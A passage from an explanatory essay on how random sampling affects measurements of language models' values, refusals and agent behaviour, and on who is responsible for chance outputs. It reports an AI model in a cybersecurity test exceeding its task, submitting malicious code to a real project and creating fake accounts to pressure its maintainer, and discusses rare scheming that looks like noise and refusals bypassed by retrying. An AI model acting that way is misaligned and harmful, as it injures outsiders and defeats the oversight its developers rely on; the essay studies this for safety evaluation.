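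The researchers estimated the percentages that one equally noisy ordering would produce, simulated 1,000 sets of answers from them, and compared the simulated violations of strong stochastic transitivity with the models' violations. The models' violations were larger. They were still larger for all 28 combinations of model and task when the researchers analysed each wording and order separately, so position bias and mixed prompts cannot fully explain the excess. The excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to about 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas.

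Unequal noise could account for some of these violations, but not for a cycle in a model's majority choices, such as the one GPT-OSS 20B produced. The model usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five orderings:

P(x over y) = Σₖ πₖ [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) · vₖ(x) / (vₖ(x) + vₖ(y)) ]

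For each comparison, the mixture selects ordering k with probability πₖ. It then chooses between the two options with equal probability in a fraction αₖ of cases, and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry model with that ordering's strengths. The effective number of orderings is 1 if one ordering has all the weight and 2 if two each have half.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | City populations |
|---|---|---|
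| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.18 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 | 3.03 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 4.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The researchers held back a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the answers to those pairs. The mixture predicted them at least as well as a single ordering in most cases, and its advantage was largest on the moral dilemmas and half-lives.

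The counts of orderings should be read with caution. DeepSeek's 4.89 is close to the maximum of five, and in simulations the method recovered five orderings less reliably than four. The fit for Qwen 2.5 on the moral dilemmas also converged poorly. One ordering was enough for Gemma 4 on those dilemmas, but its violations still exceeded the simulated ones by about 3 points, so something other than a second ordering must cause some violations. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise correlated across items could look like several orderings.

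The city results also show that a model can produce several orderings without having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, so these orderings reflect factual confusion about the city's size.

### A transitivity test of moral values

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (November 2026) removed sampling noise by reading the probabilities of the first token directly, with reasoning switched off. The models had to choose which of two situations was morally worse, such as a boy throwing rocks at cows or a former general saying publicly that he would never buy an American product. Each situation violated one of seven principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty or sanctity.

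Seven principles make 21 pairs. The researchers presented all 21 at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 12 sets per model. For each set, they tested whether one ranking could predict the favoured answer in every pair, whether each of those answers also had a probability of at least 0.9, and whether any mixture of rankings could reproduce the probabilities exactly.

| Model | One ranking | One ranking, at least 0.9 | Mixture of rankings |
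|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All models | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

A single ranking therefore fitted more often than a mixture of rankings did, though seldom firmly. The rankings were also unstable, since swapping the two situations changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, physical care fell from first place to sixth.

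Averaging hid most of this. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models satisfied both the single-ranking and the mixture test, all with physical care first and loyalty last. They call this result an artefact of aggregation. GPT-5.2's average ranking appeared in two of its own sets, but the average rankings of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok matched none of theirs. Averaging over both orders is a sensible way to cancel position bias, so the average may still describe a real overall tendency, but it does not describe a ranking that the model applies in each case.

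These results seem to conflict with those of Chawla and colleagues, who found that mixtures of rankings predicted choices better than a single ranking. But the studies had no models in common and set different standards. A mixture can predict better than a single ranking without fitting exactly, whereas a tiny discrepancy can make it fail the test of Wasson and colleagues. If A beats B 99% of the time and B beats C 99% of the time, any mixture of rankings requires A to beat C at least 98% of the time, so a rate of 97% would fail the test. Chawla and colleagues also fitted their mixtures to answers pooled over wordings and orders, which makes a mixture easier to fit. The evidence against a single ranking with equal noise is therefore stronger than the evidence that models have several rankings.

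### Numerical judgements that do not fit together

A model could rank options consistently and still be inconsistent about how much better one is than another. In August 2026, Ford and colleagues tested this with six models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B. They gave each model a description of a user's preferences about flights, apartments or hotels. In some questions, they asked for the most the user would pay for one item, and in others, for the price change that would make the user indifferent between two offers. If a user would pay at most $400 for one flight and $300 for another, and both have the same listed price, the price change should be $100.

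Ford and colleagues had each model answer 300 questions 15 times, then looked for the single set of dollar values that best fitted the average answers. They divided the questions into nine groups. Five models gave answers that were inconsistent with any single set of values in every group, while Qwen did so in four. This does not mean Qwen was more consistent, because it had the largest average error on hotels, at 45% of the typical price. For flights and apartments, the models' average errors were only 2–6%.

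More repeats would not remove these gaps, because they depend on the type of question. In 2.1% to 12.5% of the comparisons, depending on the model, the gaps also affected the ranking, and answers to the two types of question clearly favoured opposite offers. The models were estimating a described user's preferences, so this is only indirect evidence about their own values, but it suggests caution about statements such as "the model values candour twice as much as comfort".

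### What several rankings would mean for the claim

If a model does switch between rankings, that undermines claims about its overall order of values more than claims about its tendency to favour one value over another. In the example with ABC, BCA and CAB, candour, kindness and loyalty each come first a third of the time, so it is false that candour is the model's highest value. But the model still prefers candour to kindness two thirds of the time, and if that rate persists, it remains true that the model usually favours candour over kindness.

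Alternatively, the model's ranking may depend on context. In that case, the context should predict the ranking, and one ranking should be enough within each context. The 36 sets that fitted one ranking give this some support, and a model might reasonably rank principles differently for severe and minor wrongs. But the order in which two situations appear is no reason to rank principles differently, and changing it often changed the ranking. The violations that Chawla and colleagues found also persisted with the wording and order fixed, so neither can explain them.

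A model might instead contain several personas, each with its own values. Chawla and colleagues suggest something close to this when they call a model a "parliament of thoughts". A persona should keep its ranking for a whole conversation. Suppose a tester asks about all three pairs in one conversation. If the model adopts ABC, BCA or CAB at the start and keeps it, its three answers will never form a circle. If it picks one of those rankings at random for each question, its answers will form a circle a third of the time.

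The existing data can't distinguish these possibilities, because Chawla and colleagues asked about each pair in a separate prompt and their mixture selects a new ordering for every comparison. Asking all three questions in a row wouldn't settle it either, since a model may make its later answers consistent with its earlier ones. A better test would sample one opening passage of reasoning, ask each question separately from that point, and repeat this with many openings. If each opening leads to a consistent ranking but different openings lead to different rankings, that would support the persona explanation and suggest that the value belongs to the persona or the conversation rather than to the weights as a whole.

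## Long answers, actions and rare departures

Most of the measurements so far took a single word, letter or number from each answer. In ordinary use, people ask models for several paragraphs of advice, or use them as agents that run commands and browse websites for hours. A long answer depends on hundreds or thousands of random draws, and an agent's draws can lead to actions that nobody can undo. A tendency that shows up in a questionnaire may not carry over to long answers or to agents' actions.

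### Values in short and long answers

*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (June 2025) compared short and long answers from small models in five families (Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral, Qwen 2 and OLMo). In the short format, each model chose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether someone should make her health status public. The researchers inferred from these choices how strongly the model favoured each of 301 values, such as honesty and privacy. In the long format, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about a dilemma, starting with those it favoured most. GPT-4o labelled the values in each argument, and a value scored higher the earlier it appeared.

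The two sets of scores correlated only weakly, and training the models on human preferences raised the correlation only modestly. The scores also varied with the number of arguments requested, and those from 10 and 20 arguments matched each other more closely than either matched those from 5.

Random sampling explains part of the mismatch. When the researchers sampled ten long answers per question at temperature 0.9, the order of values varied between samples, especially in OLMo and on survey topics such as crime and automation. This variation limits how closely the rankings can agree with any other ranking. The formats also measure different things, since choosing an action differs from deciding which argument to put first. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and have at most 9 billion parameters, so the gap may be larger or smaller in current models.

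### Tokens that redirect an answer

In the earlier example of opening words, an answer that began with "Honestly" always ended in "tell". *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "forking token" for a point like this, where drawing a different but fairly likely token leads to a very different outcome.

To find such points, they generated one answer and went through it token by token. At each position, they swapped in every alternative with a high enough probability, had the model finish the text many times, and recorded the final answers. The chance of a given final answer at any position is an average over the possible next tokens:

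o = Σ p(w) · o(w)

Here p(w) is the probability of drawing token w next, and o(w) is the chance of that final answer once the model has drawn w. Suppose the chance of "tell" is 0.8, and the model has a 0.1 probability of drawing "However", which would lower the chance of "tell" to 0.1. The other tokens must then raise it to (0.8 − 0.01) / 0.9, or about 0.88, on average. Forks therefore determine where in the text the answer is settled, but they don't change the 80% that a tester finds by counting answers across fresh conversations.

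Bigelow and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, which is now very old, on seven tasks. Some forks came at words that obviously matter. The model named Queen Elizabeth as Britain's head of state if it had written that the current year was 2021, and King Charles if it had written 2024. Other forks came at punctuation marks, or at a choice between "that" and "who". In one question about an actress, the correct answer was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, when nearly all the probability moved to a wrong answer. Smolin and Wilder's finding that early reasoning shifts later answers suggests newer models behave similarly.

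Forks make the probability of a model's final word a misleading measure of how consistently it reaches a verdict. If a tester lets the model reason at length first, that probability will usually be near 100%, because the earlier text has already settled the verdict. The 80–20 model would look certain in every conversation, including those that end in "withhold".

When two possible answers diverge at the word "who", it is also hard to defend the claim that the model weighed candour against kindness in a particular answer, because "who" favours neither. The odds of each outcome at the start of the conversation can still reflect a value, as they did when a single token decided everything.

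### Scattered and systematic failures

When a model fails, it may fail in the same way each time or differently from run to run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The study calls the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

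Suppose "tell" is the right answer to the unwelcome-truth question and counts as 1, while "withhold" counts as 0. The 80–20 model's average is 0.8, so its squared bias is 0.2², or 0.04. Its variance is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. These add up to 0.20, so the error-incoherence is 0.16 / 0.20, or 0.8. A model that always answers "tell" to four questions and always answers "withhold" to a fifth, where it should say "tell", makes the same proportion of errors. But all of its errors are bias, so its error-incoherence is 0.

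Hägele and colleagues usually drew at least 30 samples per question. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about AI risk. They used a probability-based version of the formula for the multiple-choice questions and report that other versions gave similar results.

The clearest finding is that the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Even among answers to the same question, the longer half were more scattered than the shorter half, though about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models gave less scattered answers to easy questions, but on the hardest questions the share of errors from variance stayed level or rose slightly with model size.

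Averaging several answers divides the variance by the number of answers but doesn't change the bias. A majority vote over five runs would raise the 80–20 model's rate of answering "tell" from 80% to 94%. It would also make a model with the opposite split answer "withhold" 94% of the time.

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the paper's term "incoherence" suggests muddled reasoning, whereas the measure does not capture how often or how badly a model fails. A model with tiny errors scores as highly incoherent if the errors are nearly all variance. RobertM also argues that in most of the experiments larger models were no less coherent than smaller ones, and that bias caused by lack of ability is not evidence of a wrong goal. The research team conceded in reply that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead.

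Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, defends its main conclusion, arguing that the effect of length is extremely robust and that if a powerful model's errors were mostly variance, any unwanted goal it pursued would differ between instances. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a rival explanation for the effect of length. A long chain of reasoning can make more of the available answers look plausible than a short one, so the variation in answers may come from the questions and reveal little about the models.

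The measure has a further weakness for claims about values. If a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p) and the total error is 1 − p, so error-incoherence is p. A model that lies once in 1,000 runs therefore scores 0.999, even if every lie serves the same purpose. Sohl-Dickstein says that a deceptive schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That is right for a schemer that acts in every run, but one that acted only rarely would look like noise.

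Scattered failures are therefore weak evidence of either a bad value or a good one. A model that firmly aimed to hide unwelcome truths would hide them in run after run, which the 80–20 model doesn't do, but a model indifferent to candour would also give scattered answers. Bias can also be measured only against a right answer, so when Hägele and colleagues asked the models open-ended questions about AI risk, they could report only how much the answers varied.

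### Refusals that change with the draw

Refusing dangerous requests is a value that developers deliberately train for, but whether a model refuses still varies from one random sample to the next. *The Instability of Safety*, which first appeared in December 2025, tested four models on 876 harmful requests, each at four temperatures with five seeds. The models, all small and old by current standards, were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, from 2024, and Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, from 2025.

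A grader sorted each response into refusal, partial help or full compliance. The study counts a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of the 20 responses fall into the most common category, so an 80–20 model that gave exactly 16 matching answers would count as stable. For Llama 3.1 8B, 14.3% of requests were unstable. With a different grader, the figure was 10.4%, and the range across the four models was 6.7% to 12.0%.

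Sampling doesn't account for all of this variation. The 20 responses span four temperatures, and even at temperature 0 the category changed between seeds for 5–12% of requests. The grader caused some of those changes. For each of 9 requests, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses, but the grader didn't label them all the same.

The instability was also concentrated in certain subjects. Of 112 requests involving copyright, 89% were unstable, compared with none of 15 about self-harm. Reproducing a copyrighted passage is a less obvious harm than the others in the set, so the models' responses varied most where the right answer was least clear. One would expect this pattern from a model with a real but limited aversion to causing harm. The same instability in requests about self-harm would be more worrying.

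An occasional lapse matters more when users can try again. Among requests that the model fully complied with at least once, the median expected number of attempts before the first success was two. If a model gives a forbidden answer 20% of the time, someone who asks five times has a 67% chance of getting it.

### What "never" can mean

Sampling makes the claim "the model never deceives" almost certainly false if taken literally. The useful claim is that the model deceives less often than some stated rate. If tests find no deception, the tester can calculate which rates that result rules out.

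If the true rate of departures is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the tester looks for the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

Three hundred samples with no departures are therefore still consistent with a departure rate of up to about 1%, or as many as about 10,000 departures in a million uses. Dividing 3 by the number of samples gives nearly the same bound and is easier to remember.

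| Samples with no departures | Highest rate at 95% confidence | Possible departures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | About 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | About 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below this upper bound. The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble real use. If users put the model under pressures that the tester left out, a test that found no departures is weak evidence of how the model will treat those users.

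### Tasks with many steps

If an agent acts on a value 99% of the time at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance that it does so at every step of a 100-step task is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To complete 99% of such tasks without a departure, it would need a rate of 99.99% at each step.

Forking tokens are one reason to doubt that steps are independent, because an early draw can commit an agent to an approach that shapes everything it does afterwards. Suppose one run in 100 goes wrong at the first step and stays wrong, while the other 99 go perfectly. The agent still acts well at 99% of all steps, but 99% of tasks are clean, rather than the 37% expected under independence. If every 100-step run instead contained exactly one departure, the agent would also act well at 99% of steps, but no task would be clean.

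Agents can also correct themselves, for example by noticing a false statement in a draft and removing it before anyone reads it. Hägele and colleagues argue that variance builds up over a long run unless something corrects it, and that correction is often impossible in the real world because actions can't be reversed. An agent can't unsend an email, for example. The rate of departures per step is compatible with almost any rate per task, so measuring the rate per task requires running whole tasks and counting how many contain a departure.

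### Replaying a real incident

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has done something close to van Inwagen's rollback of Alice's choice. In July 2026, AISI was testing models with live internet access on a cybersecurity challenge. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, went beyond the task and targeted outsiders. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). No real-world harm resulted.

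AISI's *Incident Report* records unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs across several models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives 9 of 43 runs for Mythos 5 alone. That is 21%, with a 95% interval from 11% to 35%.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then replayed the worst run. In long tasks, software periodically condenses the work into a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers produced such a summary of the run up to just before the model submitted the code, then let the model continue with a simulator in place of the internet. They also added as many as 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They ran each of nine versions 25 times.

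Even with all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. By the same calculation as for "never", the true rate was probably at least 89%. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs, or 12%, with an interval from 4% to 30%.

The gap between 21% and nearly 100% comes largely from where the runs began. The model took some unsanctioned action in 21% of the 43 original runs, where it started the challenge afresh. The replays began partway through a run that had already gone wrong, moments before the act, when the outcome was almost settled. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs the rate from the start of the challenge, but the replay rate is more useful for deciding whether a late warning would stop the model.

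The replay also differed from Alice's rollback because the researchers restored an edited summary rather than the model's exact state, and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They drew fresh random numbers each time, which matches the idealised reading of replaying a model.

One explanation for such behaviour is that a model cares about the right things but loses track of them during a long task. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes testing this by repeating the relevant information immediately before the decision. Järviniemi and colleagues in effect ran this test, and the clarifications made no difference, so forgetting is an unlikely explanation here. The explicit prohibition usually did work, so in this setting Mythos 5 evidently responded far more to being told not to attack than to evidence that an attack would harm a stranger.

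The replays also show that a questionnaire can be a poor predictor of an agent's actions. At the same point in the task, the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether an attack would harm a real person and fall outside its instructions. With about four or more clarifications, it usually said yes, but it attacked just as often. Five other models sometimes attacked after saying that an attack would cause harm. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5.

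To find out whether the incident was a freak, they also placed eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios, with two to five runs of each, and read the models' written reasoning to see why they stopped:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
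| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The calculation for 300 samples applies to Opus 5.5's clean record and would allow a rate of up to 1%. But the 300 runs covered only 100 scenarios. If repeats of the same scenario always had the same outcome, the runs amount to 100 independent samples, and the bound rises to 3%. GPT-5.5 has an equally clean record over more runs, but this is weaker evidence of restraint because the model mostly stopped when it expected the attack to fail.

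All these rates are harder to interpret because the models may have suspected they were being tested. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic's newer models raised the possibility much more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't say whether those models attacked less because their values had improved or because they recognised the test. GPT-6 Astra usually stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate what it would do on the real internet. More runs would narrow the intervals but wouldn't remove this doubt, because they would use the same simulated setting.

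## Who is responsible for an answer drawn by chance

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs of AISI's challenge. The maintainer whose software project it attacked could fairly ask who was responsible. Blaming chance would be a poor answer, even if random draws helped determine which runs went wrong. The candidates are the model, the company that trained it and the organisation that ran it. Philosophers use "responsible" in several senses, and chance affects some of them much more than others.

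### Three senses of responsibility

Susan Wolf complained in 1990 that some theories of responsibility are superficial because they only trace an act to a person's values. Gary Watson replied in 1996 that tracing an act to those values is important because the act can reveal what the person stands for. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* explains, Watson called this attributability and distinguished it from accountability, which involves making demands on people and treating them adversely when they fall short. Accountability therefore raises questions of fairness. Someone whose terrible upbringing made it very hard to learn respect for others may deserve milder blame for a cruel act, even though the act may reflect badly on them.

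Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, added a third sense of responsibility, answerability. Talbert (2016), reviewing Shoemaker's later book *Responsibility from the Margins*, explains that attributability concerns character and invites admiration or disdain. Answerability concerns judgement and invites approval or disapproval. Accountability concerns regard for other people and invites gratitude or anger. Someone can be responsible in one sense and not in another. On Shoemaker's view, a psychopath deserves disdain for cruelty but isn't a fitting target of the anger that demands acknowledgement, because he can't see other people's interests as reasons.

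Chance does little to weaken the attribution of a pattern of conduct to an agent, but it can make a single act a poor guide to character. In *The Fallibility Paradox*, Sripada (2019) imagines Fei, who is deeply committed to doing well at a Stroop task. She sees colour words printed in ink of a different colour and has to respond to either the word or the ink while ignoring the other. She gets 996 of 1,000 trials right, whereas people typically make errors on 5–10% of such trials. Random noise in the brain makes a few slips inevitable. Sripada argues that Fei isn't morally responsible for her four errors because they conflict with what she cares about.

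A model that deceives 4 times in 1,000 might be like Fei, or it might value honesty slightly too little. As in Cogley's test, we can't tell which from the count alone. The 20 "withhold" answers in the unwelcome-truth case are harder to dismiss as slips, and it is more natural to attribute the whole 80–20 split to the model.

Answerability is harder to reconcile with sampling. Shoemaker thinks that an answerable agent must be able to say why she did one thing instead of another. A model can give reasons for withholding the truth but, as in the luck objection, none of its preferences explains why this user received "withhold" and the next user "tell". If the user asks, the model will probably offer an explanation anyway. That explanation is also sampled, and the models that Freedman and Toni tested often misidentified their own priorities.

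In a reply to Shoemaker, Smith (2012) sets a standard for responsibility that chance threatens less. Smith holds that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility, and that people are answerable for whatever reflects their judgements about reasons. It makes sense to ask someone to justify her contempt for a colleague, but not her height. By this standard, a user could ask a model to justify treating the friend's feelings as a reason for silence, even if the model could not explain why another run gave a different answer.

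Smith also discusses a man who fears spiders but sincerely believes that they aren't dangerous. He is answerable for both the fear and the belief, and so for the irrationality of having both. Someone could similarly object that the 80–20 model's two pieces of advice can't both be right. That criticism applies to the weights or the product, not to the conversation in which the model would have to respond, because no single conversation contains both pieces of advice.

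To judge accountability, it helps to distinguish an excuse from an exemption. P. F. Strawson argued that people who cause an unforeseen accident have an excuse, because the accident doesn't show a lack of regard for the victim. They are still the kind of agent who can be at fault. An exemption applies to agents from whom nobody can reasonably demand better, such as young children. Strawson wrote that we regard an exempt agent as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained", and developers treat models this way.

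If models are exempt from blame, the reason must be that they lack some capacity, such as the ability to understand a moral demand, so they would be just as exempt at temperature 0. Chance isn't automatically an excuse either. Shoemaker holds that someone who acts on a whim can deserve anger for disregarding others, even if the whim doesn't reflect her character. And a company that knew the risk can't claim that the result was unforeseen.

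### Keshet's case against responsible models

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility. The argument has four premises:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
2. Such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the ability to recognise its actions as its own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
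4. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, have neither intrinsic intentionality nor that ability, so they lack free will in this sense.

The first premise distinguishes deliberate deception, which expresses a commitment, from harm someone causes during an epileptic seizure, which doesn't. The second depends on a distinction between two kinds of "aboutness", which philosophers call intentionality. If someone thinks there is a dog in the yard, the thought means something to her, and she is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned rather than made a mistake. Keshet calls the thought's aboutness intrinsic and the thermometer's derived.

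The third premise treats free will as acting for reasons and owning one's actions. Keshet says that free will in this sense does not depend on indeterminism, so the argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. To defend that premise, Keshet cites John Searle's argument that manipulating symbols by rules isn't enough for understanding, and Stevan Harnad's argument that symbols defined only by other symbols have no meaning of their own. Keshet adds that models don't endorse their outputs, so the outputs are not commitments.

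Random sampling only adds support for the fourth premise, and the argument would survive without it. A model at temperature 0 would lack intrinsic intentionality just as much as one at temperature 1, and noise in Fei's brain doesn't stop her from having thoughts and commitments. Keshet is right that a random draw is not a choice and can't make a model responsible, but it doesn't follow that a random draw would remove responsibility from a system that would otherwise have it.

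The fourth premise is difficult to test, because an observer can't check whether a state means something to the system that has it. Keshet's reply to compatibilists, who think free will is consistent with determinism, is easier to examine. Keshet grants that responsiveness to reasons and ownership could together be enough, but says that statistical correlations, not reasons, govern what models do. This is a false contrast if the correlations themselves track reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the best-known standard for responsiveness to reasons, from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. The process that produces an action must respond to reasons in an understandable pattern, and some of those reasons must be moral.

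Testers can look for such a pattern in a model's odds. In the replays of the Mythos 5 incident, an explicit prohibition usually stopped the attack, but evidence that the attack would harm a stranger did not. This supports Keshet's conclusion about that model in that situation, but not a general claim about transformers.

### Whether training uses sampling

Keshet also says that sampling plays no part in training. That is true of the first stage, in which a model learns to predict each token of existing text from the real tokens before it, rather than from its own output. But sampling is part of reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model on its own sampled answers.

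A simplified version shows why sampling matters there. Suppose developers reward "tell" with 1 point and "withhold" with 0. Let θ be the logit of "tell" minus the logit of "withhold", with the temperature at 1. After each sampled answer, a basic method changes θ by:

Δθ = η (R − b) · ∂ ln p(answer) / ∂θ

Here R is the reward for that answer, b is the average reward, and η is the step size, which is 1 in this example. For the 80–20 model, b is 0.8. The derivative is 0.2 for "tell" and −0.8 for "withhold".

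1. A "tell" answer raises θ by (1 − 0.8) × 0.2, or 0.04.
2. A "withhold" answer raises θ by (0 − 0.8) × (−0.8), or 0.64.
3. Weighted by how often each answer appears, the average change is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.16.

An increase of 0.16 in θ raises the probability of "tell" from 80% to about 82%. The rarer "withhold" answers account for four fifths of the change. If the software always chose the most likely token, every answer would be "tell", every reward would equal the average, and θ would never change. The model would keep its tendency to withhold, but that tendency would never appear in its answers during training.

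Reinforcement learning also undermines Keshet's claim that the training objective captures only regularities in language. When developers reward a model for solving mathematics problems correctly, correctness is part of the objective. None of this refutes the fourth premise, because the developers choose the rewards, and a change in the weights is not an endorsement. But it makes the developers' role clearer, because they can inspect the sampled answers, and they decide what to reward and whether to stop at 80%, 99% or 99.99%.

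### Free will without random choice

List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, takes a more favourable view of models but also denies that randomness matters. On List's account, an entity has free will if it acts on goals and beliefs, it has alternatives to choose from, and its own goals and beliefs control what it does. List argues that we should accept that an AI system meets these conditions if treating it as such an agent explains its behaviour better than other available explanations do. A thermostat doesn't qualify, because a mechanical explanation of it is simpler and just as good.

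List argues that free will doesn't require indeterministic algorithms, because what is possible depends on the level of description. Only one answer can follow from the complete state of a computer, including the seed, but more than one may be possible given only the system's goals, beliefs and situation, which is the level at which we explain choices. Free will doesn't require unpredictability either. List always orders a non-alcoholic drink in restaurants, and the choice is still List's own even though friends can predict it.

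Sampling satisfies the condition about alternatives easily, perhaps too easily, since a tossed coin also has two possible outcomes if the description leaves out the exact forces on it. The control condition is harder to meet. On List's account, a mental state controls an action only if the person would not have acted that way without the state and would act the same way with it in similar circumstances. If the 80–20 model has a regard for candour, that regard was present in all 100 runs but led to "tell" in only 80. A model that answered "tell" 9,999 times in 10,000 would come much closer to meeting the condition. List's account therefore implies that free will does not require randomness, and that a lot of randomness counts against control.

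List considers the objection that a model's inconsistent answers show it has no stable beliefs. List replies much as Goldstein and Levinstein do, treating the existence of such beliefs as largely an empirical question. Finding that a model has stable beliefs would still not settle whether it is morally responsible. List thinks moral responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thought, which most animals lack even if they have free will.

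The philosopher Frank Martela applied List's conditions to two agents built on language models in a 2025 article, which Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?* summarises: Voyager, which plays the computer game Minecraft, and Spitenik, an imaginary assassin drone. Martela argues that the only workable way to explain their behaviour is to suppose that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions. Martela calls this functional free will, and says it implies neither consciousness nor an ability to alter physical chains of cause and effect.

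Explanatory usefulness may be enough for prediction, but it is a weak basis for blame. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* criticises List for conflating functional autonomy with the autonomy of a conscious being, and warns that companies could use the confusion to evade responsibility. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* shows how the confusion might arise when it reports that moral responsibility "may move from the AI developer to the AI agent itself", although Martela also says in it that free will isn't sufficient for responsibility.

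Giving some responsibility to the model doesn't generally leave less for the developer, although the word "move" suggests that it does. If a hospital hires a surgeon it knows to be reckless, the surgeon is fully to blame for a botched operation, and the hospital is still to blame for hiring them. Keshet and Martela disagree about what models are, but a developer would have to answer for its decisions on either view.

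### Answering for the odds

Holding a model to account would also be difficult in practice. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, defines an agent as accountable to a forum, such as a court or the public, if the forum can ask for information about what the agent did, discuss it with the agent, and impose sanctions. A model can provide information and discuss what it did, though not always reliably. However, Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, doubts that any real penalty for a model exists. Retraining changes a model's behaviour but looks more like repair than punishment.

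Dai adds that a text-generating model could at most be responsible for individual pieces of text, not for wider patterns of harm. When answers are sampled, people at the company can influence the wider pattern, because they can affect how many users receive a harmful answer even though they can't choose which users do.

A company that knowingly releases a model whose answers are drawn by chance should therefore be held responsible for the odds of a harmful answer. Nobody can give a reason why Ana received the harmful answer and Ben did not, but the company can explain why the risk was 1 in 10,000 and not 1 in 100,000. Perhaps further training would have cost too much, or would have made the model refuse harmless requests. Those reasons reflect judgements about what users' safety is worth, so the odds are also attributable to the company in Watson's sense. List argues that corporations can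 meet the three conditions for free will, which would allow us to hold the company itself responsible, as well as its managers.

Both the developer and the deployer affect the odds of a harmful answer. The developer chooses the training data, the rewards and the default settings, and some developers now fix the temperature as well. The deployer, meaning the organisation that offers the model to users, chooses the system prompt, the checks on the output and the number of uses. If 1 in 10,000 uses produces a harmful answer, a thousand uses will produce 0.1 harmful answers on average, and a million will produce 100. A deployer that expands from a thousand uses to a million has made a serious decision about safety, even if it changes nothing in the product.

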